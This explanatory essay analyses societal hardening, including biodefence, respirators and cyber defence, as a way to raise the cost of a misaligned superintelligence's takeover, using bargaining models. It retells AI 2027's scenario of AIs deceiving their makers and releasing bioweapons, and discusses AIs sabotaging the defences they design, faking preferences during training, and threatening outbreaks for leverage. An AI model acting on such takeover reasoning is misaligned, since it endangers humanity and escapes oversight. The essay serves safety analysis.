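# Societal hardening as a way to raise the cost of AI takeover and strengthen human bargaining

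## What is the argument, and what is it an answer to?

Societal hardening means making a society harder to attack, disable or seize, whoever the attacker is. One part is biodefence, which includes air filters, respirators, sensors that detect new pathogens early, and fast vaccine production. Another is cyber defence, and a third is resilient infrastructure, meaning power, water, food and communications systems that keep working, or recover quickly, when part of them is knocked out. The last is control over physical production, with people rather than AI systems deciding what mines, chip plants, power stations and robot factories do.

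This work is easy to justify as protection against terrorists, hostile states or a natural pandemic. People disagree about whether any of it would help against a misaligned superintelligence, which here means an AI, or a group of AIs acting together, that is far more capable than humans and has goals that conflict with theirs.

The argument that societal hardening would not help is roughly that any list of defences answers the attacks humans have thought of, and a superintelligence is better than humans at thinking of attacks. If people block everything on the list, including an engineered plague, it will use an attack that isn't on it. In the online discussion that Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) opened with *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that the method such an AI picked would probably beat any specific plan people could come up with. Demski also raised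 the problem that AIs will be designing the defences by the time they matter. If the best AIs all belong to one coalition, they can fail to produce whichever defence would stop them, or produce a bad version of it.

Together, these points make hardening look like a waste of effort, or at best a way to delay defeat. They suggest that the outcome depends on alignment, meaning whether the most powerful AI has goals that are safe for humans. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, came close to this conclusion when he wrote that misalignment may be tolerable in weaker AIs but not in the strongest ones. In his view, a misaligned AI trusted by both its makers and the US government is more skilled than its opponents and in a stronger position.

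This is a serious objection, and much of it is probably right. But concluding that defences are pointless because the AI would win assumes that the AI will fight, and fight for everything. The conflict could end in several ways. In a *total takeover*, the AI gains control of everything that matters and humans keep only what it chooses to leave them. In a *bounded capture*, it seizes some territory, computing power, industry or institutions, while humans keep real control of the rest. This could still be the worst disaster in history. In a *negotiated coexistence*, the two sides divide resources and rights in a way that both prefer to fighting, either by formal agreement or by leaving each other alone.

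### The picture of an easy win

Much of the recent argument has focused on one scenario of total takeover, the one in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) wrote this forecast as a story with two endings. They presented it as one of many possible futures, and later added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, with their median estimates somewhat later.

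In the "race" ending, a fictional American company has evidence that its best AI is working against it, but keeps using the AI because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The AI builds a successor that is loyal to it. The successor becomes a trusted adviser to the government and then runs a fast-growing economy of robots and factories. In 2029 the successor and its Chinese counterpart agree to replace themselves with a joint system, Consensus-1, which the public takes for a peace treaty. By mid-2030 Consensus-1 is short of room, so it releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the survivors, who are mostly in bunkers and submarines.

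The winner in this story loses very little, because nobody shoots back and no factory burns. If a superintelligence can really take everything with so little loss, it has no reason to accept less.

The same AIs behave quite differently earlier in the story. At the end of 2027, the American system could plausibly launch a coup, but it holds off because humans could probably still shut it down. The American and Chinese AIs strike their bargain because they would rather not fight each other. Consensus-1 then waits unusually long before its betrayal, since every month of waiting improves its chance of success. These AIs delay or settle when a fight is too dangerous, and they attack humanity once there is almost no danger left. This is fiction and proves nothing about real systems, but a reader can accept the psychology in *AI 2027* and still ask what would have happened if the attack had looked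 less safe in 2030.

### Buterin's reply

Vitalik Buterin (2025) asked roughly that in *My response to AI 2027*. Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had already been arguing for what he calls defensive acceleration. Wiblin and Harris (2024), in *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, describe this as speeding up the technologies that protect people against physical and informational threats, from vaccine platforms to satellite internet. In his July 2025 essay, Buterin doubts that superhuman AI will come as soon as 2027, but he sets that question aside and disputes the ending of the AI 2027 scenario.

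Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI something like godlike powers while leaving everyone else's ability to defend themselves about where it was. The same scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029 and nanobots as an emerging technology by 2030, and he argues that a world capable of these things can also protect its buildings and its people. If the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install sensors, lamps and filters. He considers biological attack, hacking and mass persuasion in turn, and finds the AI's success far from certain in each case.

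He does not predict that humans would win a full biological war with such an AI. He says the war would still be extremely dangerous and the result would be nothing like a clean human victory. But he argues that defences would be valuable even without such a victory, because a high probability that an attack would at least partly fail would strongly deter an AI that "already occupies a powerful position in the world", and might keep it from trying at all.

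Buterin's deterrent should work best on an AI that is already doing well out of peace. Consensus-1 in 2029 has robots, factories, the trust of governments and a growing share of the world's resources, and it puts all of this at risk if it strikes and leaves behind a few hundred million angry people with working weapons. An AI that expects its developers to shut it down next week has very little to lose by gambling. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described such a gamble in a 2025 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He said that an AI might take a very risky course, such as knocking humanity down with biological weapons and then rebuilding, and credited the idea to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. This is awkward for humans, because an AI that is doing well out of peace has already gained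 a good deal of power without fighting.

The reply also depends on three conditions, which Buterin lists. The local authorities that run physical security, whether human or AI, must not all be controlled by the leading system. That system must not be able to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control public information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to build defences. All three conditions require other AIs that are not too far behind the leader. Buterin acknowledges that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even somewhat keeps up.

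Buterin is closer to his critics here than the tone of the exchange suggests. Demski thought that Buterin's picture needs a world with many more independent centres of power than the scenario contains. He doubted that people could bring one about, since even thousands of companies would be training AIs with similar methods on similar data. Kokotajlo conceded that real events would probably look more like a messy war than the single decapitating strike in the story, though he still thought humanity's position was grim. His concession is bigger than it looks, because the AI would suffer losses in a messy war.

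On policy the two camps overlap even more. Buterin still favours alignment research, transparency rules for AI laboratories and slowing down superintelligence. The group behind the scenario now wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Hardening and alignment are compatible, but they compete for money and attention, and if Demski is right, every hour spent on hardening would be better spent on alignment.

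### Denial and punishment

Buterin's word "deterrent" comes from Cold War strategy, and the theory behind it helps explain how a respirator could deter an attack. Glenn Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) distinguishes two ways to discourage an attack. *Deterrence by denial* makes the attack likely to fail, while *deterrence by punishment* threatens losses in return, whether or not the attack succeeds. In Cold War Europe, denial mostly meant conventional forces that could stop a Soviet advance, and punishment meant American nuclear weapons.

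Keisuke Nakao's *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (2019) describes an attacker's decision in a way that also applies to AI. The attacker multiplies what it would gain from winning by its chance of winning, then subtracts the cost of fighting. It does not attack if the result is less than what it already has at peace. Denial lowers the chance of winning, and punishment raises the cost of fighting. Nakao's full model also counts what the attacker suffers if it loses. Against a superintelligence, denial would be a building where a plague does not spread or a control system the AI cannot break into. Punishment would be a credible threat to wreck the data centres and chip plants the AI needs.

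In practice the two overlap. Yamashita notes in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* that Snyder himself said nobody could draw an absolutely sharp line between them. For example, if partial defences such as filters and respirators keep half the population alive through an AI's first attack, the AI is less likely to win, and it faces a longer war in which it will lose more machines even if it wins.

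Most hardening is denial, which has some practical advantages. Yamashita compares it with punishment, drawing on Snyder's 1959 monograph. Punishment threatens great damage, but the attacker may doubt that the defender will go through with it and will find the damage hard to estimate. With denial the damage is smaller, but the attacker can be fairly sure of meeting it. A filter that is already running doesn't depend on a president's decision in the middle of a catastrophe. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) adds that a defender can show off denial through exercises and demonstrations, and that these capabilities still help with defence if deterrence fails. This last advantage is large with AI, because nobody knows whether a superintelligence would respond to deterrence the way governments do, and a respirator protects its wearer either way.

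Snyder-Beattie applied the idea to AI in the 80,000 Hours interview. The host, Rob Wiblin, had observed that germs cannot hurt an AI, so it could release them or, if people tried to shut it down, use the threat of release to bargain. Snyder-Beattie answered that biological countermeasures could therefore serve as deterrence by denial and make such weapons less appealing to future AI systems. He made the remark in passing, in a conversation mostly about pandemics, and put no figure on the effect. Still, Wiblin's example shows that hardening could matter in bargaining even if no attack ever comes, because an AI has less leverage when its threat to kill everyone is less believable.

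Nakao's model adds a significant complication because it assumes that a stronger army has a more than proportional advantage in battle. With the numbers he uses for illustration, a defender half as strong as the attacker wins one time in nine, and a defender with a tenth of the attacker's strength wins about one time in a thousand. A little more denial does almost nothing for a side that weak. It deters best by putting everything into punishment, and Nakao's example is North Korea, which let its conventional forces decay and built nuclear weapons. If humans facing a superintelligence are the much weaker side, the model seems to imply that they should wire data centres with explosives instead of buying filters.

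That would be reading too much into Nakao's model, which describes armies clashing on a battlefield. A respirator stops the same share of particles whether the attacker has one drone or a billion. A superintelligence can look for a way around the respirator, but how often it would find one depends on biology and engineering, so a formula for battles can't predict it. The warning does hold for the parts of hardening that match strength against strength, where being slightly less outmatched may be worth nothing.

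### Impossible, or only a bad choice

People tend to confuse the claim that hardening could make takeover impossible with the claim that it could make takeover a worse choice for the AI than settling for part of what it wants. The difference follows a distinction that Yamashita quotes from Snyder, that defence reduces an enemy's capabilities while deterrence influences its intentions.

The objection at the start of this section seriously weakens the claim about impossibility. Humans cannot list every attack, so they cannot promise to have blocked them all, and Buterin does not promise this. The claim about choice is harder to dismiss. A company that is nearly sure to win a lawsuit will often settle anyway, because trials are expensive and juries are sometimes unpredictable. Its strong case would rule out a settlement only if the trial cost it nothing or it did not care about the cost. Similarly,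 the objection defeats the claim about choice only if a superintelligence could win with almost no risk or use of resources, whatever humans had prepared, or would fight regardless.

Either might be true. *AI 2027* depicts the first, and a large enough gap in ability could bring it about. The lawsuit comparison also makes the hopeful view look stronger than it is in one respect, because a court will enforce a settlement between the parties to a lawsuit, while no court has authority over both humans and a superintelligence.

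The claim about choice also depends on how much risk or effort defences add. An AI that already holds most of the world's industry would weigh the value of taking the rest against the risk of losing what it has. Defences change its decision only if the added risk or effort outweighs that value. How much risk or effort they add, and how much of the world an AI would leave to humans to avoid it, depend on what the AI values as well as on what people build.

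## How does the cost of fighting change what an AI would take?

Political scientists use a standard model of decisions like this to explain why countries go to war. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that both sides lose something by fighting. However a war ends, both sides would have done better to agree on that outcome beforehand without fighting. So to explain why a country fights, even when it expects to gain more than it loses, one has to explain why it couldn't do better still by threatening war and then accepting a deal. The same reasoning applies to a misaligned superintelligence that would probably win a war against humans.

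### The bargaining range

We can set the total value of everything humans and the AI are competing for to 1. If they fight an all-out war, the AI wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise humans do. Fighting costs the AI c_A and humans c_H, whoever wins, with both costs measured as shares of the total value.

If the AI fights, it gets everything with probability p and nothing otherwise, and it bears a cost of c_A either way. War is therefore worth p − c_A to it on average, and it will accept any peaceful share at least that large. Humans win with probability 1 − p and bear a cost of c_H, so war is worth 1 − p − c_H to them. They will accept any deal that leaves them at least that much, so the AI's share can be as high as p + c_H.

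The *bargaining range* is every division between these two limits:

p − c_A ≤ the AI's share ≤ p + c_H

Humans get whatever the AI doesn't. They can hold out for at most 1 − p + c_A and need not accept less than 1 − p − c_H.

Fearon illustrates this with two people dividing $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the $100. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

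The width of the range is c_A + c_H, which doesn't depend on p. If the costs are the same, an AI with a 99% chance of winning has as much to gain from avoiding a war as an AI with a 50% chance, but the stronger AI will want nearly everything in return. In this model, some settlement beats war whenever war has any cost, even without hardening. Hardening affects how much the settlement leaves for humans. It can also make a settlement easier to reach by widening the range, since a range only three points wide disappears if the two sides disagree slightly about the odds.

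### Which numbers hardening changes

Biodefence mostly lowers p, because the AI can no longer count on a plague to kill or disable enough people. It also lowers c_H, since fewer people die. Cyber defence lowers p by keeping weapons, power grids and data centres out of the AI's control, and it raises c_A if failed break-ins expose the AI or use up resources it needs.

Resilient infrastructure lets humans keep going after a first strike, which lowers the AI's chance of winning (p) and raises its cost of fighting (c_A) by making the war longer. Human control over physical production probably works mainly by raising c_A, because a war could cut off chips, electricity and repairs that the AI can't yet supply for itself. If the AI can't replace what it loses, p falls as well.

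Lowering p, the AI's chance of winning, by one point moves both ends of the range one point in humans' favour. Raising the AI's cost of fighting increases only the most that humans can hold out for, while lowering humans' own cost increases only the least they need to accept. Protecting people therefore improves humans' bargaining position even if it doesn't affect the AI, because humans who expect to survive a war can turn down a bad offer.

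Here is an example with invented numbers. In an unhardened world, p is 0.98, c_A is 0.01 and c_H is 0.02. War is worth 0.97 to the AI and nothing to humans (1 − 0.98 − 0.02 = 0), so a settlement leaves humans with between 0 and 3%. Now suppose hardening lowers p to 0.85 and raises c_A to 0.10. Suppose also that the longer war does humans more damage, so c_H rises to 0.05 despite their better protection. War is now worth 0.75 to the AI and 0.10 to humans, so a settlement leaves humans with between 10 and 25%.

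The largest share humans can hold out for has risen by 22 points, 13 from the AI's worse odds and 9 from its higher cost of fighting. The smallest share they should accept has risen by only 10, because they gain the same 13 from the AI's worse odds but lose 3 to the longer war. Humans are still in a bad position, since the AI would win a war 85% of the time and would get at least three-quarters of everything in any deal.

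Now suppose the AI already holds 80%, perhaps after years of running companies and building factories. In the unhardened world it attacks, because war is worth 0.97 and peace only 0.80. In the hardened world war is worth only 0.75, so the AI does better by leaving things as they are. This doesn't require it to sign an agreement or disclose that it considered attacking.

This is Buterin's point about an AI that already occupies a powerful position. With the same numbers, his deterrent fails against an AI that holds only 40%, because it would gain by attacking the hardened world too. To keep the peace, humans would have to give it another 35 percentage points.

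The basic model gives the limits of a deal, but not where between them the two sides will settle. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of later work, discusses bargaining in which one side makes a final offer and the other must accept it or fight. It quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that when both sides know each other's limits, the first to make a firm offer gets the better deal. A country can commit itself to an offer by moving soldiers into disputed territory and ensuring that withdrawing them would be too humiliating.

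A superintelligence would probably be quicker at this than any government. If it makes the final offer in the hardened example, humans get about 10%, however much a war would cost the AI. Raising c_A then gains humans nothing in bargaining, though it may still stop the AI with 80% from attacking. Lowering p helps in both situations.

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies bargaining theory to AI and counts the costs of war a little differently. War destroys a share d of everything at stake, and the winner takes what remains. If the AI wins with probability p, war is worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to humans. A deal leaves neither side worse off than war if the AI's share is between p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), a range of width d. With even odds and a fifth of everything destroyed, war is worth 0.4 to each side, so the AI's share can be anything from 40 to 60%.

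The two versions differ most when one side is much stronger. In Goldstein's version, the loser gets nothing however much the war destroys, so the expected damage falls mainly on the side that expects to win. An AI with a 98% chance of winning bears 98% of the expected damage, because it would probably have owned the factories and power grids that the war destroys. But Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power, and accepts that the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in ability widens.

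### An AI that cares less about each extra share

So far we have assumed that 80% is worth exactly twice as much to the AI as 40%. This makes the AI risk-neutral, meaning it is indifferent between half of the stake for certain and a coin flip for the whole. A risk-averse AI values each extra piece less than the one before, so it has a reason to take the certain half.

Suppose the AI's utility, the value it puts on an outcome, is the square root of its share. Winning everything is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, so a war that costs the AI nothing and that it wins with probability p is worth p. A guaranteed share x is worth √x, so the AI accepts it if √x is at least p, which means x is at least p².

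When p is 0.85, the AI would settle for p², or about 72%, so humans could keep about 28% even though the AI's only reason to avoid war is the risk of losing. When p is 0.98, humans could keep only about 4%. If fighting also reduces the AI's utility by a tenth of what total victory would give it, then at p = 0.85 it would settle for (0.85 − 0.1)², or about 56%, and humans could keep about 44%.

The argument requires only diminishing returns, not the square root specifically. As Baliga and Sjöström note, with diminishing returns a guaranteed share p of the resources is better than bearing the losses of a fight for a probability p of winning them all, so both sides do better by dividing resources in proportion to strength than by going to war.

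Humans have diminishing returns too. Most people care much more about surviving with a little than about going from plenty to even more. If human utility is also the square root of the share, humans with a 15% chance of winning would accept about 2% rather than fight, even if they ignored the deaths a war would cause. Caution on both sides makes peace more attractive, but an AI that bargains hard could exploit humans' caution to leave them with a much smaller share.

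An AI could also prefer to gamble. Fearon assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling with their countries, and compares one who does to a compulsive gambler. If the AI's utility were the square of its share, and war cost it nothing, then at p = 0.85 it would refuse anything under 92%. Humans in the hardened example will concede at most 90%, so no deal is possible. Raising the AI's cost to 0.10 lowers its minimum to 87%, which makes deals between 87% and 90% possible again.

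The model also requires that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over. Baliga and Sjöström mention sacred places, where neither side may accept less than complete control. An AI that wants to make sure nobody ever builds a rival to it might be in the same position, because a partial ban on rivals would be of little use to it. Fearon thinks truly indivisible disputes are rare, since people can usually add side payments or take turns. He notes that Mafia families have shared out construction contracts by lottery. Computing power, energy and land are easy to divide, so for most goals an AI might have, indivisibility seems a smaller worry than the AI's attitude to risk.

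### An AI that wants the universe

The model measures costs as shares of the stake, so they depend on how much the AI stands to gain. Fearon points out that two states with little to gain from beating each other have high costs in this sense, even if neither expects much damage. Conversely, an AI with a lot to gain can have low costs even if it expects heavy damage, which is bad for humans. One example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and values each one equally. If victory on Earth would let it turn the whole reachable universe into paperclips, losing every factory on Earth in the process would matter very little by comparison, and c_A would be close to zero.

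If c_A falls from 0.10 to zero in the hardened example and nothing else changes, war becomes worth 0.85 to the AI, so the AI that holds 80% now attacks.

This AI still cares about the chance of losing the war, because if it loses the war, it loses the universe. Damage to its data centres affects its decision if the damage could make it lose, but hardly matters if it would only have to rebuild. Hardening therefore helps to the extent that it lowers p, and almost any effort that only raises the cost of fighting is wasted.

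Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, works out what it would take to buy off such an AI. If it has a 50% chance of taking over, it would want more than half of the universe in return for not trying. Paying that much would be expensive and could help the AI seize the rest, and the AI might not believe that humans would ever pay. Even for a small favour, such as help with safety research that would cut its odds of takeover from 50% to 49%, humans would have to promise it almost 2% of the universe.

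The invented cases compare as follows:

| Case | p | c_A | c_H | Least the AI accepts | What humans could get | Does an AI with 80% attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhardened, risk-neutral AI | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 97% | 0 to 3% | Yes |
| Hardened, risk-neutral AI | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 75% | 10 to 25% | No |
| Hardened, risk-neutral AI with a cosmic stake | 0.85 | about 0 | 0.05 | 85% | 10 to 15% | Yes |
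| Hardened, square-root AI, war free to it | 0.85 | 0 | 0.05 | 72% | 10 to 28% | No |

### Training AIs to settle for little

Thornley and MacAskill want AI companies to train their systems to care very little about extra resources once they have a small amount. In their running example, the AI's utility is 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars. The first $100 gives this AI 63% of its maximum utility, and $500 gives it more than 99%, so even owning the universe would add less than 1%.

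If this AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over and a 51% chance that humans will pay what they promise, an offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. Thornley and MacAskill convert this to a wage of roughly ten cents a day. An AI whose risk aversion is 10,000 times weaker needs $3.94 million, which is still affordable if the AI does the work of a superintelligence.

An AI with preferences like these mostly compares its chance of winning with its chance of getting paid, and a deal is possible if the second is higher. Hardening lowers how much the AI must trust humans for this to be true. With the invented odds used earlier, it must be more than 98% sure that humans will keep their word before any payment can tempt it in the unhardened world, but only more than 85% sure in the hardened one. The lower threshold matters because, as Thornley and MacAskill admit, developers and users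 are likely to make AIs plenty of fake offers, which could make real ones harder to believe.

They also admit that their plan fails with an AI that is almost certain to win, and they intend it for earlier, weaker systems. In *Risk averse AIs*, a discussion of the proposal on the forum LessWrong, Thornley calculated that their example AI, with a salary worth $800 in total, would attack only if its chance of success were above 99.97%. This calculation generously assumes that the salary is certain. Critics in the discussion worried that deals would merely delay a takeover until the AI was surer of success. Thornley answered that humans could meanwhile get a lot of safety research, as well as evidence that the AI was misaligned.

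One commenter suggested that a powerful AI with modest wants might take over for safety, so that humans could never interfere with the little it has. Thornley accepted that takeover could eventually become the most reliable way for an AI to secure even goals that need few resources. Such an AI might see a well-armed humanity as a reason to attack. Respirators and vaccine plants lower its odds of winning without threatening it, but missiles aimed at its data centres make peace look dangerous. If AIs turn out to be cautious, this favours spending on denial before punishment.

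It is an open question whether this kind of caution can be trained, but there is some early evidence. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to train it into four language models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, including a utility formula like Thornley and MacAskill's. They then trained each model to answer open-ended questions about risky decisions as it would if the description were in its prompt.

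The researchers tested the model on multiple-choice gambles, a format they had kept out of this training. In one, the model has a hypothetical $70,000 and must choose between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. With either option, it otherwise loses the whole $70,000. A risk-neutral agent would pick the second option, while the intended character would pick the first.

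The trained models were competitive with others trained directly on questions of this kind. In new formats, such as ones that buried the decision in a larger task or replaced the percentages with words like "likely", the best Qwen versions made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, against 46 to 57% for the directly trained ones. With Gemma, the directly trained versions did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of caution. Training unintentionally strengthened all four models' preference for immediate rewards.

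These results make the idea look feasible, but they come from choices about imaginary money, which are very different from a decision about whether to take over. Dhoot and colleagues also describe earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, in which risk aversion that models had learned with small sums carried over only partly to enormous ones. A commenter on LessWrong worried that a scheming AI could fake the preference during training. Thornley thinks developers could instil such a simple preference before any scheming starts. He may be right, but humans would find out only when an AI had a real chance to take over.

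### Takeover compared with trade

The AI's choice depends on what it can expect from peace as well as from war. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats the value of peace as a separate question. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), he argues that the classic case for expecting a takeover relies heavily on the assumption that some AIs could take over very easily. Without that assumption, we have to ask how bad a failed attempt would be for the AI, and how much better a successful one would be than the best outcome it could get peacefully.

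Carlsmith also explains why modest goals don't protect against takeover if takeover is very easy. In an example he takes from Nick Bostrom, an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has made one. In the comments on the Alignment Forum copy of *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, he repeats an older comparison: few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Hardening is an attempt to make takeover more difficult.

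Some philosophers doubt that AIs would seek power in the first place. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the leading defences of the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. He concludes that none of them establishes a version strong enough to support the argument that AIs will disempower humanity. If he is right, some misaligned AIs would not need to be deterred. It would still be unwise to plan on this, because hardening is meant for the AIs that do need to be deterred.

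The researcher Matthew Barnett gave the fullest case for peace in his comments on Carlsmith's essay. He argued that an AI could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services, and lawfully buy what he called a gargantuan number of paperclips. A violent takeover would take a lot of resources and might fail, and everyone who stood to lose, including other AIs, would have a reason to resist. Barnett also doubted that AIs would unite against humans, and expected any big war to have humans and AIs on both sides.

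Kokotajlo replied that Carlsmith's assumption of an easy takeover already covered these costs and risks. Barnett disagreed, because an easy takeover can still not be worth the trouble. He also argued that as takeover gets easier, the AI may have less to gain from it compared with a compromise. The bargaining model supports him. In the unhardened example, war is worth 0.97 to the AI, so it stays at peace if trade will bring it 98%, which leaves humans with 2%.

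The LessWrong user RobertM thought the peaceful alternative would be worth almost nothing to such an AI. He expected its values to have almost no overlap with human ones, and he didn't think humans would manage to commit themselves to sharing the future with it. If he is right, hardening on its own can't do much. An AI that expects nothing from peace will attack the hardened world for 0.75, or even for 0.10. Humans would have to offer something the AI wanted and believed it would get.

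Barnett also argued from ordinary life, where people with different values live alongside each other and rarely try to conquer one another. Thornley and MacAskill attribute this partly to diminishing returns, since most people can get much of what they want without ruling the world.

Erich Grunewald, another commenter, pointed out that the Neanderthals died out even though violence against them was dangerous for modern humans too, trade might have been safer, and no single human was in charge. Barnett answered that this shows only that a less capable population sometimes disappears, and that he was disputing the claim that it happens by default. That seems a fair reply, but it doesn't rule out the same outcome for humans.

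Owen Cotton-Barratt observed that Barnett's argument reassures only people who worry about violence. An AI could take over lawfully, and Barnett said he wouldn't find that very bad in itself. Cotton-Barratt was more alarmed, and imagined AIs that had won peacefully deciding that humans used too many resources, then reducing people's rights and numbers until a small population lived in something like a nature reserve.

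Hardening lowers the upper limit of the bargaining range, which is the largest share an AI can hold before humans would do better to fight. Air filters and secure control systems have this effect even though they can't stop an AI from buying things. In the unhardened example, humans would get nothing from a war, so they have no reason to fight however much the AI acquires. In the hardened example, war is worth 10% to them, so they would do better to fight once the AI's share goes above 90%. An AI that understood this would have a reason to stop buying before then, or to strike first.

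## What does biodefence take away from an AI?

An AI that decided to strike first would have good reason to use a pathogen rather than bombs, because a pathogen kills people without wrecking the factories, power stations and data centres the AI would take over. In the bargaining model, a pathogen gives the AI a high chance of winning (p) at very little cost to itself (c_A), apart from the loss of any human workers it still needs, while the cost to humans (c_H) is enormous.

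Human governments have more reason than an AI to hesitate over a doomsday pathogen. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that one would be a poor deterrent even for North Korea. It would kill the country's own leaders, and nobody can know how well it would work, because it can't be tested the way governments test nuclear weapons. An AI can't catch a disease, but it would still have to guess how one would spread through a real population, and defences make a wrong guess more likely.

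As Wiblin pointed out, an AI might also get what it wants just by threatening an outbreak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people think there is a 50% chance the AI would carry out its threat if they refused its demands, and that they would lose 80% of everything at stake in the outbreak. Their expected loss from refusing is 40%, so they do better to give in to any smaller demand. If filters, respirators and vaccines would limit the loss from an outbreak to 20%, the expected loss from refusing falls to 10%, and people can turn down a demand for 30% that they would otherwise have had to accept.

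This works only if decision-makers trust the defences, because a government that expects its respirators to fail will give in just as it would without them.

### Buterin's eighteenfold reduction

Vitalik Buterin suggested that methods already under development could together cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of perhaps 10 to 20. He estimated that cleaner indoor air, from filters, ventilation and germicidal ultraviolet light, would cut transmission by a factor of 4. Passive tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, so that they can quarantine, would cut it by a factor of 3. Even a crude boost to the immune defences of the airways would cut it by a further factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18.

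A disease's basic reproduction number is the average number of people that one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If defences push the number below 1, the outbreak dies out. Textbooks usually put measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, between 12 and 18. The 18-fold reduction in Buterin's example would bring that down to between 0.67 and 1, so measles would die out or, at the top of the range, just about hold steady. His claim that even measles could no longer spread is therefore right for that example, but only barely. With a tenfold reduction, the low end of his estimate, each case would still lead to between 1.2 and 1.8 more.

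Buterin cites no trials for any of the three factors, and they look like round numbers meant to show what might be possible. Cleaner air has the firmest physical basis, because engineers can measure what share of particles a filter removes. But removing 75% of the particles doesn't necessarily prevent 75% of infections, since people can infect each other face to face before the air reaches a filter. The testing factor depends on how much of the spread happens before a test can detect the infection, which varies by disease. The immune boost is the most speculative factor, although also the smallest.

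Multiplying the factors also assumes that each measure works equally well on the infections the others have missed. Suppose someone with measles would infect twelve people, nine in shops, schools and offices and three at home. Perfectly clean air in public buildings would prevent the nine, a fourfold reduction. A test that sent the person home to quarantine would prevent the same nine, and the three people at home would still fall ill. Together, the two measures would achieve a fourfold reduction instead of a twelvefold one. The immune boost overlaps less with the others because it protects people wherever they breathe in the pathogen.

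Uptake matters even more. If only half of all buildings get cleaner air, half of infected people act on a test, and half of the population takes the immune boost, the average reduction falls from 18-fold to about 2.9-fold, even if the factors multiply. Each case of measles would still cause four to six more. An engineered pathogen could be more contagious than measles, so even full uptake might not stop it.

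Getting the reproduction number below 1 would still be a big achievement, because the AI could no longer rely on people to spread the disease for it. At 0.67, every person the AI infected directly would lead to about two further infections. If it infected a million people, about three million would fall ill before the outbreak ended. To reach billions, the AI would have to deliver the pathogen to a large part of the world's population itself, which takes far more equipment and is much harder to hide. Snyder-Beattie made a similar comparison with chemical weapons, which don't copy themselves, so an attacker has to get them to every victim.

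### The four pillars

Snyder-Beattie's own plan aims to keep people alive and society working until scientists find a treatment or vaccine. It relies less on stopping transmission altogether. Its four pillars are protective equipment, protected buildings, early detection and medical countermeasures. According to Wiblin, Snyder-Beattie's team thinks the plan could at least halve the risk of the worst biological catastrophes.

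The protective equipment is mainly the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubbery mask with replaceable filters. Snyder-Beattie gave these figures for the model he brought to the interview:

| Feature | Snyder-Beattie's figure |
|---|---|
| Particles filtered out | about 99%, a 100-fold reduction |
| Reduction if both people wear one | 10,000-fold, because it also filters the breath going out |
| Shelf life | about 20 years, on current testing |
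| Filter life in constant use | about six months |
| Faces it fits without training | about 90% |
| Target price | $10, ideally $5 |

Wiblin paid about $50 for each of his respirators. At $10 each, respirators for every American would cost about $3.4 billion, or $170 million a year over their 20-year shelf life. By comparison, Snyder-Beattie estimates that the United States spends about $10 billion a year on missile defence. Covering only the 30 million essential workers would cost $300 million, which he thinks a group of philanthropists could raise without the government.

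The 99% applies only while the mask is on and sealed. Someone who takes it off for 5% of their time in contaminated air will breathe in about 6% of the particles, so their protection falls from 100-fold to about 17-fold. Beards break the seal. The masks are hard to talk through and fill with condensation, and Snyder-Beattie admitted that he had never worn one for a full working week. He expects people to be more careful with a disease that kills almost everyone it infects than they were with COVID, which seems likely, at least for the first few weeks.

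People have to take their masks off to eat and sleep, so the plan also needs protected buildings. One option is to fill the air with an invisible vapour of propylene glycol or triethylene glycol, which damages and dries out microbes. Theatres use the same chemicals in fog machines. Studies in military barracks in the 1940s found that the vapour cut the pathogens in the air by a factor of about 10,000. Snyder-Beattie called that result close to a best case and expects about a 30-fold reduction in a real building, where air keeps moving in and out. He also wants more research on the effects of breathing the vapour for long periods. Another option is to blow filtered air into the building, and he thinks about 60% of American houses already have furnace fans strong enough to do this. He would like more use of ultraviolet light, but doesn't think anyone could install it everywhere within two years.

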